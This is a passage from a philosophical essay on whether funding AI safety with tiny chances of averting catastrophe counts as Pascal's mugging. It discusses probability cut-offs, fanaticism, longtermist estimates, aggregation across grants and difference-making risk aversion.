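Lewis argues that a one-in-a-million chance isn't Pascalian, because sensible people routinely spend money and effort on chances of that size. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of a failure on a typical flight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners have a second engine, crews rehearse engine failures in simulators, and pilots plan for one in a briefing before each take-off. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped the briefing would almost certainly land safely, but nobody thinks the briefing is a case of Pascal's mugging.

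Lewis makes the same point about engineers who inspect buildings, though perhaps only one building in a million collapses each year, and about astronomers who watch for asteroids, though a catastrophic impact is very unlikely. He accepts that society may overspend on some of these precautions, but says that objection is about costs and benefits, which is different from refusing to consider such small chances at all.

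The aviation example supports a single grant less than it seems to. An airline sets a policy for millions of flights, and over that many flights an engine failure is close to certain. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so a donor's small chance of preventing one can't average out over repeated trials.

Voting is closer to the donor's position, because each election is a separate event and one person casts one vote. Even in the closest states, a voter in the 2008 presidential election had only about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it. Anyone who applies Buffon's cut-off, or even treats Lewis's one in a million as one, has to say that this chance gave nobody a reason to vote. A donor can accept that and vote for other reasons, such as loyalty or civic duty. But someone who votes to change who governs, and also thinks a one-in-a-million grant is Pascalian, needs to explain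 why the two cases differ.

### Objections to any cut-off

The most damaging objection to ignoring small probabilities is that the verdict depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Buffon's man of 56 can ignore the 1 in 10,190 chance that he dies today. By the same mortality tables, his chance of dying within a year is about 3.5%, which he can't ignore if he has a family and no will. Whether he can ignore the same danger therefore depends on whether he thinks in days or years. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this partition sensitivity.

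*Against the de minimis principle* argues that a rule for ignoring small risks will either require people to ignore things they should not, such as a person's certain death, or be unusable by ordinary people. Suppose someone is sure to die in one of a million equally likely ways. Each has a probability of one in a million, so Buffon would set every one to zero and ignore the certain death. To avoid this, the person applying the rule has to find all the related risks and add them together, which takes more information and computing power than anyone has.

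*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from a similar case, a lottery in which every outcome is improbable but none deserves to be ignored. (The discounting is named after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who by 1728 had suggested treating tiny chances as zero.) If a lottery has ten million tickets, each with a different prize, ignoring every improbable outcome would mean ignoring the whole lottery. People who discount small probabilities therefore need a procedure that separates harmless cases from problem ones.

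A cut-off also discards information, so it gives no guidance on probabilities that fall below it. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists this among the standard objections, although it defends the practice. Suppose two organisations run equally good training programmes at the same price, but one also has a 1 in 10 million chance of averting a catastrophe. Choosing that one costs no more and can only help, but a donor who rounds the chance down to zero has no reason to prefer it.

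The proposals in the table are also arbitrary. They differ by a factor of 200 billion, and it is hard to see what evidence could decide between them. Buffon asked what people fear and Condorcet asked what they willingly risk, but we can't infer from either what a donor should do for strangers. Buffon noticed that people who don't fear sudden death still write down the details of a friend's deposit on the day they receive it. He attributed this to honesty and concern for the friend's peace of mind. Another reading is that people take smaller risks seriously when someone else would bear the loss, and donors to AI safety are acting almost entirely for others.

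Despite these difficulties, people have kept proposing ways to discount small probabilities. Barrington lists about 20, from Daniel Bernoulli's in 1738 to Monton's. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* drops the numerical threshold and would let people ignore possibilities that are abnormal enough to need special explanation if they happened. Winning a lottery is improbable but needs no special explanation, because some ticket has to win, so on this view people couldn't ignore it. The same seems true of casting a decisive vote, and perhaps of a grant paying for the one piece of research an AI company turns out to need. People could ignore the stranger's power over God's coin, because it would need a great deal of explanation.

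Giving up cut-offs altogether also has a drawback, because it can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, which is preferring a tiny chance of something good enough to any certain but modest benefit. The argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps from a certainty of saving 1,000 lives. Each step cuts the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten, which looks like an improvement. After about 1,375 steps, the chance of saving anyone is down to one in a million, and the number of lives has well over a thousand digits. Anyone who refuses this final gamble must either say that one of the steps made things worse or deny that a chain of improvements adds up to an improvement. Accepting the gamble and both ways of refusing it have defenders, but all three positions are uncomfortable.

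### How much the case depends on an enormous future

Someone can avoid this debate if the payoff needn't be astronomical to make up for the small chance of success. Whether that is true of AI safety depends on the rate at which spending reduces existential risk. Philosophers who defend the importance of the far future often assume much lower rates than grantmakers do, to show that their argument holds even on pessimistic assumptions.

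Greaves and MacAskill set out the best-known argument of this kind in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). A critical blog post, *against longtermism*, quotes a version in which they suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants cuts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, for example from 0.1% to 0.099%. That is $10 billion per basis point. They also assume that the effect is roughly proportional to the spending and that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people are still to come. A $10,000 donation then has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting the catastrophe and saves 100,000 lives in expectation.

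The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes the worry that it is fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1 in 100,000 chance when the same money could almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections to their view. One of their answers is that denying fanaticism also has implausible consequences, such as those in the argument by small steps.

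Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, makes the far more pessimistic assumption that $1 million lowers the probability of extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minute probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views about how the world works, however, the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

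The next table compares these assumptions with the prices that Zhang and Habryka gave. The last column shows how many people a catastrophe would have to kill for the donation to match global health charities at $5,000 per life saved.

| Assumption | Chance that $1 million averts a catastrophe | Cost per life, counting only people now alive | Lives that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's bar | 1 in 1 million | $125 | 200 million |
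| Habryka | 1 in 10 million | $1,250 | 2 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100 million | $12,500 | 20 billion |
| Tarsney | 1 in 50 trillion | $6.25 billion | 10 quadrillion |

At the first two rates, the 8 billion people now alive are more than enough. That payoff is large, but anyone can check it, and a donor needs no view about space settlement or the far future. Greaves and MacAskill's rate requires another 12 billion lives, which the next few generations would supply. Only Tarsney's rate has the structure of a Pascalian mugging, in which the probability is so small that only an astronomical payoff could justify the spending. At his rate, even $10 billion has a 1 in 5 billion chance of averting extinction, so the entire cause would fall below every proposed level except Monton's.

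Some philosophers think the far future can matter most even for people who discount tiny probabilities. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, grants that something seems wrong with a theory on which tiny chances of huge payoffs determine what to do. She argues that ignoring such chances protects people from Pascal's mugging but doesn't undermine longtermism.

### Estimates that nobody can check

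The table uses each rate as given. Some critics object more to where a probability came from than to its size. One of Lewis's readers holds that no probability is too small to act on in itself, since voting can be worthwhile however large the electorate. On this view, a tiny probability is Pascalian only if someone more or less made it up.

The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, thought there was usually no good theoretical reason to put a very small probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. A $1 million grant would save a present life for $12.50 at the first probability and for $1.25 million at the second. If nobody can tell which probability is right, the calculation can't show whether the grant saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets.

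Another writer recommends the rule of thumb that *probabilities might be off by one percentage point*, because people can't measure small probabilities directly and have to derive them from imperfect models with imprecise inputs. If a $10 billion AI safety programme reduces risk by 10 basis points per billion, the estimate of 1% becomes anything from zero to 2% under this rule. For a $1 million grant at the same rate, the margin of error is 10,000 times the estimate. The rule is too crude for asteroid risk, but it fairly describes how imprecise anyone's estimates are for AI safety. The writer suggests spending a fraction of a portfolio on work whose value depends on a small probability.

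Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to lower an estimate, though. Suppose a funder thinks a grant's chance of averting a catastrophe is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The average is about one in 2 million, so the possibility that one in a million is a thousand times too high only halves the grant's expected value. If the funder instead thought one in a million might be too low, the expected value would rise.

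Fragile estimates deserve a heavier discount when there is reason to expect them to be too high. One reason, given by Karnofsky, is that spectacular results from guesswork usually shrink on closer study. Another is that the person who supplies the number may gain from it. A reader of Lewis's essay suggested that people have learned to reject large promised benefits with unverifiable probabilities because doing so protects them from swindlers, but he dropped his plan to test the idea. The mugger can name any payoff he likes, and so can a fundraiser who cites 10⁵⁰ future lives. A fundraiser who cites only the people now alive can still exaggerate the probability, but not the stakes.

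Some critics distrust made-up probabilities and others distrust small ones, so they would accept different bets. The first group would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance backed by good statistics, but most of the second would not. The reverse is true of a 1% chance based on a guess. Estimates for AI safety as a whole are of this latter kind, so a high estimate doesn't answer the objection that the evidence is weak. Lewis would respond to that objection by discounting the estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then taking the reduced figure at face value.

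### Adding up many grants

One of Thornley's readers changed the alley example to involve a huge number of actions, each contributing a little, that together are certain to make a huge difference to whether people go to hell. An altruist should want every action taken, because the total benefit far exceeds the total cost. But someone who refuses each action because its own contribution is too unlikely to matter will refuse them all, and everyone will go to hell.

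The same thing can happen with grants. At 10 basis points per billion dollars, 10,000 grants of $1 million together have about a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe. Someone who applied Buffon's cut-off to each grant separately would reject them all, and so give up a chance a hundred times larger than the cut-off.

The natural reply is that a donor with $1 million decides on only one of the 10,000 grants, and the other 9,999 will go ahead or not regardless. The donor buys a one-in-a-million chance. The 1% chance comes from all the grants together, and nobody makes that combined decision. The reader who proposed the argument conceded part of this, treating a single isolated action as a separate and less clear case.

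This reply works at most for small donors. Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, does choose a large set of grants. At the same rate, a year of its giving has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and it would be odd for its staff to reject every grant in the set because each one's chance is too small. It would also be odd if a grant were reasonable for a foundation but Pascalian for a private donor funding the same project at the same price.

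Many small chances of success don't always add up to a large one. In Pascal's mugging, if the stranger is lying, giving him a thousand wallets achieves no more than giving him one. Similarly, if every AI safety grant relies on the same doubtful assumption, such as that AI companies will adopt what researchers discover, then all the grants together can't have a better chance of success than the assumption has of being true.

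Yudkowsky rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by vast payoffs, but he applies this to whole projects, not to each dollar spent on them. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, one more dollar changes the probability of success by only a tiny amount, and he doesn't think that makes the dollar a Pascalian bet. He would call it one only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to cut off discussion of alternatives.

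Yudkowsky's test and Thornley's both rule out giving money to the stranger in the alley, but they can differ on a $1,000 donation to a programme with a 1% chance of success. Thornley would ask whether the donor's own chance of averting a catastrophe is large enough. That chance is 1 in a billion if each $1 billion spent reduces existential risk by 10 basis points. For Yudkowsky, the programme's 1% chance is enough to show that the donation isn't Pascalian.

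### Wanting to make the difference oneself

A donor might accept that the grants add up and still want their own money to achieve something. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, ask whether someone who cares about the good of the world can consistently have this preference. Their example is Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but she sees only a minute chance that her money would make the difference, perhaps one in a trillion trillion. She is tempted to fund global health instead. (At 10 basis points per billion, her chance would be a quadrillion times better than that.)

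Evie might explain her choice as caution. Greaves and colleagues point out that this makes sense only as difference-making risk aversion, which is caution about one's own contribution and the attitude Duffy modelled, and not as caution about how the world turns out. They then construct cases in which difference-making risk aversion conflicts with wanting the world to be better.

In one case, a coin is about to be tossed. If nobody acts, the world will be worth 10 units on heads and nothing on tails. Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 units on tails.

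| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | slightly more than 20 |

Options A and B each give an even chance of a world worth 10 or one worth about 20, but the better outcome is slightly better under B. Someone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose B, but a donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing chooses A, because A is certain to add something.

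Another case involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both men choose them, exactly one will succeed. If each wants to be sure of his own contribution, both choose the safe projects, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat, and note that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to a very similar problem.

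Suppose that 20,000 donors can each fund a different AI safety project, and that exactly one of the projects will avert a catastrophe, but nobody knows which. Each donor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting it. If they all follow Buffon in ignoring chances this small, the catastrophe happens, even though funding all the projects would have prevented it.

The argument is weaker against donors who avoid existential risk work because its odds are unknown. In another example, two people each bet on an urn to save lives. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other has an unknown mix but a slightly larger prize. One person wins on black and the other on red, so if both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. People who dislike unknown odds in their own contribution both choose the urn with the known mix, which guarantees the smaller prize, when choosing the other would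 have guaranteed the larger one. This is collective defeat again, but such people need not make the mistake in the coin example. A donor who objects to the fragility of AI safety estimates therefore has a somewhat stronger case than one who objects to the long odds.

Greaves and colleagues consider what might justify Evie's preference anyway. She may want her life to have meaning and feel that a sacrifice that changes nothing was wasted. They cite Monton as arguing on these grounds that an altruist need not maximise expected value in Pascalian cases. They reply that many such donors look for meaning in being benevolent, and that it is hardly coherent to pursue that kind of meaning through a preference that works against the good of the world. They don't claim that the preference is always wrong, since people may have moral aims besides benevolence, and they admit that the argument from collective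 defeat is not conclusive. If they are right, Duffy's finding that slight aversion of this kind can turn a project's value negative should not affect what a purely benevolent donor funds.

Looking at the world as a whole also changes which probabilities a donor has to consider. If the baseline risk is 10%, a donor deciding whether to make a $1 million grant at the middle rate is choosing between a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 9.9999% chance. Both are far above any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. The one-in-a-million figure appears only when the donor subtracts one from the other to find their own contribution.

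But the same argument would also permit paying the mugger. Paying Thornley's stranger changes the chance of hell from 50% to very slightly less than 50%, and neither probability is small. A donor who cares only about the outcome and won't ignore small differences needs another reason to refuse. Two good reasons are that the money could reduce the chance of disaster by more elsewhere, and that the stranger may be no more likely to help than to harm. A funder likewise has to ask whether another project would avert more risk for the money than an AI safety grant, and whether the grant might raise the risk.
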